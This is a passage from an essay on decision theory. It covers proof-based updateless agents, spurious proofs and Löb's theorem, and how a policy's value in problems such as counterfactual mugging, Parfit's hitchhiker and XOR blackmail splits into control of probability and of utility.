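An agent that searches this program for its own code finds it only in the line about the extra $1,000. If it thinks it controls only that line, it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Nesov concludes that a problem statement should not specify where the agent's choice makes a difference. Even a correct hint can mislead. If the world program receives the agent's act as a labelled input while the predictor still runs `agent2()`, the problem is unchanged, but the label draws attention away from the forecast. He would rather substitute everything in, discard any record of where the pieces were joined, and have the agent work out the dependence from the two definitions.

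Conditional probability does not help much with this problem. Given a complete description of a deterministic world, any act the agent will not take has probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein point out that probabilities conditional on such an act are undefined, because P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A) becomes 0/0. An agent that knew everything about itself could therefore evaluate only the act it was going to take.

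### Choosing by proof

The procedure comes from Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The agent has the source code of the world program and of itself, and it does the following:

1. It searches, up to a fixed maximum length, for proofs of statements of the form "if agent() = A, then world() = U".
2. Among the statements it has proved, it finds the one with the largest U.
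3. It returns the A in that statement.

In Newcomb's problem it soon proves two statements:

- if agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000;
- if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000.

The agent doesn't need to examine its own code for this. It puts 1 or 2 in place of `agent()` and does the arithmetic. With `world2()`, it must first prove that `agent2()` and `agent()` have the same output, and then it can substitute in the same way. It then returns 1, and the world program returns 1,000,000.

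Nesov calls a statement that justifies an act in this way a "moral argument". He traces the agent's control to an unusual property of sentences such as "agent() = 1". The agent usually cannot work out whether the sentence is true before it decides, but it can make the sentence true by deciding. Whatever follows from the sentence is then also true, including a statement about the world program's output. That output was fixed all along, but the agent's deliberation is part of what fixed it. Nesov calls this ambient control because the agent affects the outcome wherever something follows from its decision, not only where its hardware is.

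### Why false premises do no harm

In formal logic, a conditional is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. The agent takes one box, so the statement "if this agent takes both boxes, it wins fifty million dollars" has a false "if" part and is therefore true. The agent would take both boxes if it could prove this statement.

It can't, as long as it is unable to prove which act it will take. Suppose it proved that taking both boxes yields $1,000 and also that it yields $2,000. The two outcomes can't both occur, so it could infer that it will not take both boxes, and from that prove that taking both yields any sum. If its search had enough room left, it would find a proof that taking both yields an enormous sum, and it would take both boxes after proving that it would not. This can't happen if the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. The agent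 therefore finds only one outcome for each act, and the acts it rejects appear to lead to consistent possible worlds, even though "world() = 1,000" is in fact logically impossible.

The agent cannot itself use this argument to work out that it will take one box, because it would have to know that its proof system is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

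If an agent proves that an act leads to some utility and then takes that act, it gets that utility. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) shows this with a variant in which the agent proves lower bounds, such as "if agent() = 1, then world() is at least 1,000,000". Taking the act makes the antecedent true, so if the proof system is sound, the agent gets at least the proven amount. Only one-boxing can yield a million, so an agent that searches for proofs long enough has to take one box.

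There is no such guarantee for the acts it rejects. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post imagined a world where act 1 yields 1,000 and act 2 yields 5, and an agent that relies on a source of logical judgements instead of proofs. The source assigns high confidence to two conditionals: if the agent takes act 1, it gets 1, and if it takes act 2, it gets 5. The agent therefore takes act 2 and gets 5. Both conditionals are true, the first only because the agent doesn't take act 1, but the agent has lost 995 by relying on them. A true conditional can therefore be a bad guide to choice. Slepnev's agent relies on conditionals it can prove, which excludes this example, but some provable conditionals are just as bad.

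### Five dollars or ten

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that takes $5 when it could take $10. The agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The agent does find such a proof, which is surprising because the universe pays out whichever amount it takes.

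Let P be the statement that if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing. Then:

1. Suppose P has a proof. A long enough search finds it, and the agent takes the $5.
2. In that case P is true. The agent gets $5 for taking the $5, and the claim about the $10 holds because the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's proof system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that conditional.
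4. By Löb's theorem, a system of this kind that proves "if P has a proof, then P is true" also proves P.
5. So P does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

Every step of the proof is valid, but the agent turns down $10 because of a claim that is true only because it turns down the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious. Thinking longer does not correct the mistake, since the agent needs a long search to find the proof, and the agent never takes the $10 to see what happens.

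They admit that they rigged the example slightly by making $10 the default and $5 the response to a proof. An agent that collects every proof it can and then chooses the act with the largest proven payoff is safer because, as explained above, if it could prove that it won't take the $10, it could also prove that taking the $10 brings a fortune. But an agent that settles for the first outcome it proves for each act can still go wrong. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, traces the failure to such an agent's knowledge of its own search. If the agent knows that it would find any proof of "the $10 brings nothing" before other proofs about the $10, a similar argument leads it to take the $5.

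Looking at short proofs first works in this simple universe, where the correct payoffs have very short proofs, but it isn't reliable in general. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev builds an agent that checks a proof from an outside program and acts on it if it is valid. The outside program can supply a valid proof that the act worth 5 is the best available, even though another act is worth 10. Slepnev then adds a long, pointless calculation to the part of the world program that pays out the 10. A genuine proof about that payoff must include the calculation, but the spurious proof can leave it out and stay about as short as before. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs were a problem for such agents.

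People don't get stuck like this. Demski and Garrabrant observe that someone who knows they will take the $10 can still consider taking the $5. They may think something silly about the $5, such as that they would have to be blind to choose it, but this does no harm because the $5 still looks worse. The formal agent instead holds an absurd belief about the better option, and nobody has quite explained how people avoid doing the same.

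### Taking any act one has proved one will not take

Nesov suggested a remedy, which Slepnev wrote up in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The agent first checks whether its proof system proves that it will not take some act. If so, it takes that act immediately, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. Otherwise, it finds an outcome that provably follows from each act and takes the act with the best outcome. To avoid an arbitrary limit on the length of proofs, Slepnev gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any statement has a proof.

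Suppose the system proved that the agent would not take the $10. The agent would then take it, and the system would have proved a falsehood. A sound system therefore never proves this, and the agent never has to carry out its threat. Such a system also can't prove the spurious claim that taking the $10 brings nothing. The agent can easily prove that taking the $10 brings $10, and the two claims together would imply that it won't take the $10. The agent can therefore prove only the correct payoffs, so it takes the $10. By the same reasoning, it takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with an identical twin.

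The rule may be hard to avoid, even though it seems perverse. Benson-Tilsen considers agents that know only the list of acts and the list of possible outcomes, and that record the first outcome they prove for each act. He shows that the only search strategy that guarantees them the best result is to start with the best outcome on the list for every act. This amounts to playing chicken, because an agent that could prove it would not take an act would immediately prove that the act leads to the best outcome on the list.

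He is not satisfied with the rule himself. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent able to rewrite its code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious probabilistic version is to take any act that has probability zero, but in one framework this may give the act only an infinitesimal probability, which does not ensure that the agent has sensible expectations about it.

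*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a harder case. Act 2 has utility 5. Act 1 has utility 10 if Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent, and 0 otherwise. Mathematicians are as sure of its consistency as of most things, so act 1 seems to have utility 10. The agent takes act 1 if Peano arithmetic proves that act 1 has utility 10, and otherwise takes act 2.

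Peano arithmetic can prove that act 1 pays nothing. Suppose the agent takes act 1. Then there is a proof that act 1 pays 10. Peano arithmetic can also verify that the agent has found this proof and so takes act 1. It therefore proves that the payment is 10, and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So if the agent takes act 1, Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and the payment is 0. The agent takes act 2 and gets 5.

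Playing chicken doesn't obviously solve this problem, because Peano arithmetic never proves that this agent will avoid act 1. (If it did, it could also prove that act 1 yields 10, and the agent would take act 1.) The case also casts doubt on the hope that comparing proof lengths would separate real consequences from spurious ones, because the misleading conditional here doesn't come from a proof that its antecedent is false.

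Another idea is to leave the agent slightly unsure of its own act, so that no option has probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein object that the probabilities may then be well defined but irrelevant. They consider an agent that will take the best act only if cosmic rays have damaged its circuits. Taking the best act is then evidence of damage, so the agent may judge the act to be bad. An agent could instead learn from real experience by occasionally trying each act at random, but Demski and Garrabrant give an example where this experience misleads. An agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may not foresee a single random theft, or may not hold it against the agent, but won't hire an agent whose policy is to steal.

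### Graphs and proofs compared

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) compares proof search with a graph of logical dependence. A counterpossible is a logically impossible supposition, such as a deterministic program returning something other than what it does return.

As with FDT, nobody has a general method for drawing the graph. Part of the difficulty is telling which physical processes run the agent's algorithm, even when a copy is written in another programming language or has deliberately scrambled code. Finding every exact copy would not be enough, because other processes can be partly correlated with the agent. For example, if an opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, a suitable graph has arrows from both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness to the opponent's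 act.

With proof search, the agent doesn't have to locate itself in the world program, because a proof about what follows from its output covers every copy of it there. Soares and Fallenstein's version goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first act that provably leads to the current one. In a twin's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, it looks for a proof that some act brings 3 and finds none, since the twin defects whenever the agent does. It then proves that cooperating brings 2, and cooperates.

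Starting with the best outcome protects the agent when it reasons about itself, as in Benson-Tilsen's result, but not when it evaluates another program's options. Suppose a program always returns Low, which is worth 1, although Med would be worth 2 and High would be worth 3. The procedure can prove that this program never returns Med, so it can also prove that if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it names Med as the program's best option. The method explains how an agent can weigh its own options, but gives no general account of what would have happened if somebody else had acted differently.

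Chance is also easier to handle with a graph than with proof search. No one can prove that cooperating with the 80% opponent brings 2, because sometimes it doesn't. To get a provable figure, the programmer has to write the probabilities into the world program and have it return an expected value. Otherwise, the agent must condition on its own act, which again leads to division by zero. Proof search therefore works well where the dependence is exact, but the near-twins that caused trouble for FDT remain a problem for both methods.

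Soares and Fallenstein doubt that a satisfactory general method for reasoning about counterpossibles must exist. The more recent *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines an equilibrium for agents whose policies may be functionally related, and mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma can be such an equilibrium. But the definition assumes a commonly agreed way of evaluating what would happen if an agent changed its behaviour, so it takes part of the answer as given.

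### Does a counterfactual need a utility of its own?

In Nesov's model, the agent works out both how the outcome depends on its act and what the apparent alternatives are from the definition of the actual world. Nesov concludes that nobody has to supply a list of alternative worlds or utilities for them, and that the agent needs a utility only for the actual environment. The "value of counterfactuals" is then a by-product of the conditionals the agent proves. For example, an agent that takes one box has proved that taking both would yield $1,000, but there is no world, even a merely possible one, in which this program takes both boxes. The $1,000 is a number in a proof, and the agent doesn't need to care about anyone who receives it.

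An agent can compare its options, including acts it won't take, without assigning value to impossible worlds. It can also affect an output that its code and the world's code already determine.

Counterfactual mugging raises a different issue, because the $10,000 depends on how a coin fell. The model has no coin in it, but we can add one by writing the two branches into the world program with their probabilities:

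```
def world():
    heads = 10000 if agent() == "pay" else 0
    tails = -100 if agent() == "pay" else 0
    return 0.5 * heads + 0.5 * tails
```

The agent proves that paying gives 4,950 and refusing gives 0, so it pays. It is maximising the output of one constant program, and in that sense it values only the actual environment. Suppose instead that after the coin lands tails, we write a shorter program that returns only the tails amount. The agent now proves that paying gives −100 and refusing gives 0, so it refuses. Proof search works equally well on both programs, so it doesn't determine which one we should give the agent.

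Nesov's replies to readers make clear which he would choose. His model doesn't include observations. An agent that will observe something makes "a single conditional choice", in effect a policy, regardless of what it observes. He thinks observations affect how a plan unfolds but not what the agent is trying to achieve. He also regards the world program as part of the agent, and planned to replace it with a statement of the agent's preferences. Slepnev had originally called the function `utility()`.

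On this reading, the heads branch stays in the program because the agent's preferences included it from the start, and seeing tails gives no reason to delete it. This position is coherent, but someone who refuses to pay can accept everything about proofs and ambient control and still say that the actual environment is the one where the coin landed tails. Nesov's claim that counterfactuals need no utility of their own is then true in a fairly limited sense, since the program that defines the agent's utility already gives the heads branch a weight of one half.

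## When does a policy change the probability of a situation, and when its utility?

An agent controls a situation's probability if its policy changes how likely the situation is, and controls the situation's utility if its policy changes what the agent receives in it. In the program for counterfactual mugging, heads and tails each have a weight of one half whether the agent pays or refuses, so its policy affects only the amounts of money. In other problems, the policy also affects the weights, because it makes the agent more or less likely to face a certain choice.

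To measure the two kinds of control separately, divide the ways things might go into situations, such as "the coin lands heads" or "the agent receives a letter", so that exactly one of them arises. Let P(s | π) be the probability of situation s given that the agent has policy π. Let U(s, π) be the utility the agent receives in s with that policy, averaged over anything still uncertain. The value of the policy is

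V(π) = Σ P(s | π) U(s, π)

where the sum runs over all the situations. If the agent changes from policy π to policy π′, its expected gain is V(π′) − V(π). Adding and subtracting Σ P(s | π′) U(s, π) divides the gain into two parts:

V(π′) − V(π) = Σ [P(s | π′) − P(s | π)] U(s, π) + Σ P(s | π′) [U(s, π′) − U(s, π)]

The probability term, before the plus sign, is what the agent would gain if the probabilities changed but each situation kept its old utility. The utility term, after the plus sign, is the effect of the changed utilities, weighted by the new probabilities.

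This split is a way to organize the comparisons below, not an established result in decision theory, and it depends on which policy is the baseline. Using the new utilities in the probability term and the old probabilities in the utility term would give the same total, but usually different parts. Below, the baseline π is always the policy with the lower value.

### Four problems compared

In counterfactual mugging, the two situations are heads and tails. Switching from refusing to paying leaves both probabilities at 0.5, so the probability term is zero and the utility term equals the whole gain of 4,950.

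Parfit's hitchhiker works differently. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take it to town if it agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give her the money. She can't enforce the agreement, but she is very good at detecting lies and leaves behind anyone she thinks won't pay. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. The agent is now in town and must decide whether to pay.

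CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay, because paying gains them nothing once they have arrived. If they can foresee this in the desert, they can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves them there.

Suppose for now that the driver is never wrong. The situations are "in town" and "left in the desert". Count death as 0 and life as 1,000,000. A refuser never reaches town and a payer always does, so a change from refusing to paying gives:

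- a probability term of (1 − 0) × 1,000,000 + (0 − 1) × 0 = +1,000,000;
- a utility term of 1 × (999,000 − 1,000,000) = −1,000.

The total is 999,000. The agent's policy gets it to town and makes being in town slightly worse.

The probability term here uses the utility a refuser would have in town. The rules of the problem specify that utility (the refuser would have its life and its $1,000), even though a perfect driver never takes a refuser there. If we instead use paying as the baseline for utilities, the probability term is 999,000 and the utility term is zero, so the whole gain counts as control of probability.

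Yudkowsky and Soares call this problem "precisely equivalent" to transparent Newcomb, in which the agent can see the million and must decide whether to leave the $1,000. The figures support this. Suppose the agent would take both boxes if it saw that the million was missing. If it changes from taking the $1,000 to leaving it when the million is there, the probability term is 1,001,000 − 1,000 = +1,000,000 and the utility term is −1,000.

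Yet some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest this is because death in the desert is vivid in one story and the money left behind is vivid in the other, or because cheating someone who saved your life feels like a betrayal. They put little trust in intuitions that depend so much on how the story is told. Unlike the agent looking at the boxes, the hitchhiker has also promised to pay. That may be a good reason to pay, but it is a moral reason, which the calculations above don't include.

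The third pattern comes from the termite letter, which Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", meaning one or the other but not both). The predictor sends its demand for $1,000 to exactly two kinds of owner: those with a sound house who will pay, and those with termites who will refuse. Termites cost $1,000,000, and we let their chance be 0.01. The situations are "letter" and "no letter":

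| | Letter | No letter | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | probability 0.99, −$1,000 | probability 0.01, −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| Policy of refusing | probability 0.01, −$1,000,000 | probability 0.99, $0 | −$10,000 |

Refusing is the better policy, so we start from paying. The probability term is

(0.01 − 0.99) × (−1,000) + (0.99 − 0.01) × (−1,000,000) = 980 − 980,000 = −979,020

and the utility term is

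0.01 × (−1,000,000 + 1,000) + 0.99 × (0 + 1,000,000) = −9,990 + 990,000 = +980,010.

They add up to 990, because the agent saves $1,000 whenever its house is sound.

The two terms are about a thousand times larger than the gain because changing the policy moves the labels "letter" and "no letter" from one kind of house to the other. "No letter" means termites for a payer but a sound house for a refuser. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the agent's policy changes the chance that it sees the letter but not the chance that it has termites. If we swap the baselines, even the signs reverse, to +980,000 for probability and −979,010 for utility.

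| Problem | Change of policy | Probability term | Utility term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse → pay | 0 | +4,950 | +4,950 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuse → pay | +1,000,000 | −1,000 | +999,000 |
| Transparent Newcomb | Take the $1,000 → leave it | +1,000,000 | −1,000 | +999,000 |
| XOR blackmail | Pay → refuse | −979,020 | +980,010 | +990 |

An agent that updates leaves out a different part of the gain in each problem. Once in town, the hitchhiker gives "in town" a probability of 1 for both acts, which removes the probability term and leaves only the $1,000 fare. Counterfactual mugging has no probability term to remove. The agent that has seen tails instead drops the heads part of the utility term, worth +5,000, and gives full weight to the $100 loss. An EDT agent that opens the termite letter considers only the "Letter" column, where paying looks far better.

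### What the agent's observations rule out

An agent in town that knows the driver is never wrong can infer that it will pay, because the driver brings only people who will pay and she has brought this agent. Refusing would contradict what the agent knows. *Decisions are not about changing the world*, a LessWrong post, solves many of these problems by listing the possible worlds. With a perfect driver, it finds only two, one in which the agent pays and survives and one in which it doesn't pay and dies. An EDT agent that was certain of all this could not evaluate refusing, because it would have to condition on an act with probability zero.

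Nothing similar happens after the coin lands tails. The agent knows that the coin landed tails and that the predictor is perfect. The predictor would have rewarded it on heads if it pays now, but not if it refuses. Paying and refusing are both consistent with everything the agent has seen. An argument for paying therefore has to rest on what would have happened on heads, and whether the agent should care about that is a separate question.

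The post *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes all-upside from mixed-upside cases by whether the gains go to the deciding agent or to its other possible selves. A commenter replied that the gains go to different possible selves in both. In the commenter's view, counterfactual mugging differs because the deciding agent exists whatever it does, whereas in an all-upside case it can "destroy the world" it is in by acting differently. The hitchhiker fits the all-upside description, because an agent whose policy was to refuse would never be in town.

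Nesov generalizes this point, arguing that an agent's policy determines which of its instances exist as well as how they act. He imagines rooms, numbered 1 to 5 on the outside, that may contain copies of an agent. Each copy writes the same whole number on a blackboard. A room has an occupant only if its number is within 1 of the number written. If the agent's policy is to write 3, there are copies in rooms 2, 3 and 4. If its policy is to write 7, every room is empty, even though we can imagine a copy writing 7. Nesov takes this as a reason to think of the agent as the algorithm that the copies run, since no single copy can control whether the others exist.

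An agent should not always do what its observations imply it will do. Suppose the agent in XOR blackmail can inspect its house after opening the letter and before answering, and the predictor takes this into account. The agent opens the letter and finds the house sound. The predictor sends a letter to the owner of a sound house only if the owner will pay, so the agent can infer that it will pay. Refusing would contradict its observations, as in the hitchhiker's case. But refusing is the better policy, because an owner of a sound house who would refuse never receives the letter and keeps the $1,000. The contradiction alone therefore gives the hitchhiker no reason to pay the driver. Paying her is the better policy because a hitchhiker who would refuse dies in the desert instead of reaching town.

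A reply to the commenter under *Two Types of Updatelessness* describes the contrast differently. A commitment rules out possible worlds in both kinds of case, but doing so is definitely an improvement in all-upside cases and a gamble in mixed-upside cases. The reply suggests that this distinction may not always match whether the deciding agent would still exist, and in fact it does not always match.

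To see this, change counterfactual mugging so that the predictor, on tails, asks for the $100 only if it forecasts that the agent will pay. The values of the two policies are still 4,950 and 0. But an agent that would refuse now never hears the request, so its policy affects whether the request occurs. Paying is still a gamble: compared with refusing, it brings $10,000 on heads and costs $100 on tails. The original Newcomb's problem, with a perfect predictor, is the reverse case. The agent sees a closed box whatever its policy is, and one-boxing is better by $999,000 for certain. With perfect predictors throughout, the problems fall into four groups:

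| | The better policy is sure to do at least as well | The better policy is a gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Policy doesn't affect whether the agent faces the choice | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual mugging |
| Policy affects whether the agent faces the choice | Parfit's hitchhiker, transparent Newcomb, XOR blackmail | Counterfactual mugging where the predictor asks only payers |

XOR blackmail belongs on the left because refusing costs nothing extra if the house has termites and saves $1,000 if it doesn't.

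An agent in the modified mugging can truthfully say that refusing would contradict its having heard the request. This is unlikely to persuade anyone who was reluctant to pay in the original problem, because if the agent had been a refuser, the predictor would have left it alone on tails and it would still have its $100. Counterfactual mugging seems to trouble people because the agent knows it has lost the gamble, rather than because its policy had no effect on whether it would hear the request.

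### When the driver makes mistakes

The hitchhiker's contradiction depends on the driver never being wrong. Suppose instead that she judges both payers and refusers correctly with probability q. A payer then reaches town with probability q and a refuser with probability 1 − q. A change from refusing to paying gives:

- a probability term of (2q − 1) × 1,000,000;
- a utility term of −1,000q.

With the 99% accuracy that Yudkowsky and Soares give the driver, these come to +980,000 and −990, for a total gain of 979,010. Transparent Newcomb with a 99% accurate predictor gives the same two figures. Paying the driver is the better policy whenever q is above about 0.50025, which is barely better than chance.

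In counterfactual mugging, the predictor's errors change only the utility term, which falls from 4,950 with a perfect predictor to 4,850 with one that is 99% accurate. The probability of tails is one half regardless of the predictor's accuracy.

Errors also weaken the logical difference between the two problems. A driver who is 99% accurate brings one refuser in a hundred to town. That refuser keeps both its life and its $1,000, which is the best possible outcome. *Decisions are not about changing the world* acknowledges that the world with the highest utility is the one where the agent fools the driver, but points out how improbable that world is. Yudkowsky and Soares are somewhat tempted to break free and take the extra money, but they likewise answer that an agent inclined to do so doesn't get the chance 99 times in 100.

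Being in town is now strong but not conclusive evidence that the agent will pay, since the driver would bring a payer 99 times as often as a refuser. As her accuracy falls towards one half, this ratio falls towards 1, and the agent's policy has less effect on whether it reaches town. In counterfactual mugging, the corresponding ratio is always 1. Control over the probability of a situation therefore comes in degrees, with the perfect driver at one extreme and counterfactual mugging at the other.

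If someone would pay the driver but not the mugger because refusing is impossible for an agent in town, that reason does not apply to a driver who is right 99% of the time. Paying is still overwhelmingly the better policy as judged from the desert, but that judgement is made before the agent learns that it has arrived, so the argument has the same form as the one for paying the mugger. With a fallible driver, the policy of paying is also a gamble, since the agent is rescued if the driver judges it correctly and dies if she wrongly thinks that it will cheat her. The odds are much better than in counterfactual mugging, but an agent in town also already knows how the gamble turned out.

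### Worlds, states and situations

So far the situations have been whatever seemed natural in each problem. Two standard frameworks in decision theory, which sit at opposite extremes, show that the split between changing probability and changing utility depends heavily on that choice.

In the framework of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, an agent assigns a utility to each fully specified possible world. Such a description includes everything the agent cares about, so the utility of a world can't depend on the policy. The value of a policy is the average of these fixed utilities, weighted by the probability of each world given the policy:

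V(π) = Σ P(w | π) U(w)

The utility term is then always zero, and all control is control of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares express EDT, CDT and FDT with a formula of this form, in which the utilities of outcomes are fixed and the theories differ only over how probable each outcome is in the hypothetical case where the agent performs a given act. They quote the philosopher James Joyce's remark that decision theories do not offer "competing theories of value".

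*Decisions are not about changing the world* goes further, claiming that an agent never changes anything and only learns which world it lives in. A commenter objected that people change things in the ordinary sense all the time, for example when they steer cars. One can list worlds and multiply each one's utility by its probability without taking a side in this dispute.

In Jeffrey's framework, counterfactual mugging has four worlds with fixed utilities: heads with the reward (10,000), heads without it (0), tails with payment (−100) and tails with refusal (0). A policy of paying gives the first and third worlds a probability of one half each, and a policy of refusing gives the second and fourth one half each. The expected gain of 4,950 from paying now comes entirely from control of probability, whereas it came entirely from control of utility when we divided the situations by the coin flip.

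The statistician Leonard Savage took the opposite approach in 1954. He begins with states, which are ways the world might be that do not depend on what the agent does. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state, and its value is

V(f) = Σ P(s) U(f(s))

where f(s) is the consequence of act f in state s. The probabilities are the same for every act, so the probability term is always zero, and an agent controls only what happens in each state. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms will choose as if it were maximising a sum of this kind.

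A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* pointed out that in Savage's theorem an "act" can be any function from things the agent doesn't control to things it cares about. A whole policy therefore qualifies, and an agent that ranks policies in accordance with the axioms will choose the one with the highest expected utility, which in counterfactual mugging means paying. This derives updateless choice from a standard theorem, but it assumes that the agent should rank policies. Someone who refuses after tails can satisfy the same axioms by ranking the two acts that remain.

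The states, however, must be outside the agent's control. The commenter's example is the absent-minded driver, whose route has two identical junctions and who can't remember whether it has already passed one. Turning off at the first junction is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The junctions can't be Savage's states, because the driver reaches the second only if it continues at the first. The split would also not work here, because it requires that exactly one situation arise, and the driver can pass through both junctions on the same trip.

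Judging the junctions separately causes trouble. Always continuing beats always turning, by 1 to 0, but a driver that continues at the first junction does better to turn at the second. Whole policies cause no such trouble. If the driver continues with probability p at each junction, its expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

We can put the hitchhiker into Savage's form by choosing suitable states. With a 99% accurate driver, let the states be "the driver judges the agent correctly" and "the driver judges it wrongly":

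| | Correct (probability 0.99) | Wrong (probability 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | 999,000 | 0 |
| Policy of refusing | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Paying still gains 0.99 × 999,000 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 979,010, but the whole gain now comes from control over utility. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate the value of each output in transparent Newcomb this way. The random element in their model is a variable that determines whether the predictor is accurate.

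A causal decision theorist could object to the choice of states. Once the agent is in town, its act doesn't affect where it is, so "in town" and "in the desert" also seem to be states in Savage's sense. With those states, refusing is better by $1,000 in town and makes no difference in the desert. Savage's framework requires states that are independent of the act, but it doesn't determine whether causal independence is enough. In Jeffrey's framework, the same disagreement is about which probabilities to use, and the framework doesn't settle that either.

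XOR blackmail shows how much the division matters. Here is the same change from paying to refusing, with the same total of 990, divided in four ways:

| Situations | Probability term | Utility term |
|---|---|---|
| Letter or no letter | −979,020 | +980,010 |
| Termites or no termites | 0 | +990 |
| The four combinations of these | +980 | +10 |
| Fully specified worlds | +990 | 0 |

The division by termites has the form that Savage requires, and the division by worlds is Jeffrey's. The 10 in the third row comes from the case with both a letter and termites, which has a probability of 0.01 under the policy of refusing. In that case, the refuser saves the $1,000 that a payer would have handed over. All four rows are correct, so it makes no sense to ask whether refusing works by changing probabilities or utilities without first specifying the situations.

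### Dividing by what the agent observes

The least arbitrary choice is to divide situations by what the agent observes when it decides. A policy assigns actions to observations, so anyone who states the problem fully has already said what the observations are. We can then take the observation on which the agent is about to act, and ask whether its probability depends on the policy:

| Observation | Probability if the agent would pay | Probability if the agent would refuse |
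|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging: the request | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hitchhiker, perfect driver: being in town | 1 | 0 |
| Hitchhiker, 99% driver: being in town | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| XOR blackmail: the letter | 0.99 | 0.01 |

This comparison doesn't change if we divide the other situations more finely. For example, if we split heads in counterfactual mugging into "the predictor pays out" and "the predictor doesn't pay out", the probability term for a change to paying becomes +5,000 and the utility term becomes −50. The problem then looks very like the hitchhiker's, because the policy brings about something good at a small cost. But the request still has a probability of one half under both policies. The comparison can also show an effect on probability that the split misses. In the version where the predictor asks only payers, dividing by whether the request comes gives the same terms as the original,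 0 and +4,950, because a refuser would receive 0 with or without a request. Yet changing to paying raises the probability of hearing the request from 0 to 0.5.

On a causal graph, the corresponding test is whether what the agent observes lies downstream of its decision rule. It does in the graph that MacDermott and colleagues draw for transparent Newcomb. In a similar graph for counterfactual mugging, the agent would observe the coin, and no arrow would lead from the decision rule to the coin.

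The last two rows of the table have the same figures, but the hitchhiker should adopt the policy that makes their observation more likely, and the owner of the house should adopt the one that makes their observation less likely. The test determines only whether a policy affects the probability of an observation, not whether the agent should want to make it.

By this test, an agent in Newcomb's problem controls only the utility of its situation, because it sees a closed box whatever its policy is. This may seem odd, since its policy changes how likely the box is to be full. If the box is transparent, the agent controls the probability of what it sees. *Decisions are not about changing the world* calls the transparency superfluous, arguing that a perfect predictor leaves the same two results either way. That is right for an agent that would do the same thing whatever it saw. But a transparent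 box also allows policies that respond to its contents, such as taking both boxes only if the million is there, and an agent that updates has more to update on.

An agent that chooses by V(π) can ignore whether its policy changes a situation's probability or its utility. The policy's value is the same however one divides the situations, and a dollar of expected utility counts equally whichever change produces it. The distinction matters to someone who would pay the driver but refuse the mugger. They can define it precisely by whether the agent's policy affects the probability of its present observation. They then need a reason why an agent should consider that effect but not its policy's effects in situations where the observation never occurs.

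## Which games between several players turn on the distinction?

Most of the predictors discussed so far follow a rule set by the problem. But a player with its own interests responds to a forecast only if it gains by doing so, and it may forecast badly. Both facts matter for threats, which work by changing how likely a situation is.

### Fighting a bully

Retaliating against an attacker often leaves the victim worse off than giving in would. In those cases, a policy of retaliating can benefit the victim only by making an attack less likely. In a 2010 LessWrong discussion under the post *A Proof of Occam's Razor*, Slepnev suggested, based on updateless decision theory, that someone attacked by a bully should try to do as much damage as possible and disregard any harm to themselves, because they benefit if others predict this response.

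Suppose giving in costs the victim $100 and fighting back costs $1,000 in injuries and legal trouble. The bully attacks only people he expects to give in, and he judges both kinds of people correctly with probability q. Someone who would give in then expects to lose 100q, and someone who would fight expects to lose 1,000(1 − q). Fighting is the better policy only if q is above 10/11, or about 0.91. The threshold is this high because fighting costs ten times the loss it might prevent. The hitchhiker pays a small price for a large benefit, so the driver needed to be right only slightly more than half the time.

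Wei Dai replied nine years later that updateless decision theory does not support Slepnev's advice. The original theory assumes that an agent can see its own source code, and nobody had really formulated a version for humans. Even a human version would probably not recommend fighting, because a bully can't read the victim's code or simulate the victim's decisions well. The bully is therefore about as likely to expect a fight whether or not the victim would fight. A victim who fights also risks arrest, a lawsuit or further retaliation. In the example, if a policy of fighting lowers the chance of an attack only from 0.5 to 0.45, it raises the expected loss from $50 to $450.

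That seems right for a single encounter with a stranger. If the same bully will return, or other people are watching, fighting back can prevent later attacks by ordinary causal means. Much of the intuitive appeal of Slepnev's advice may come from such cases.

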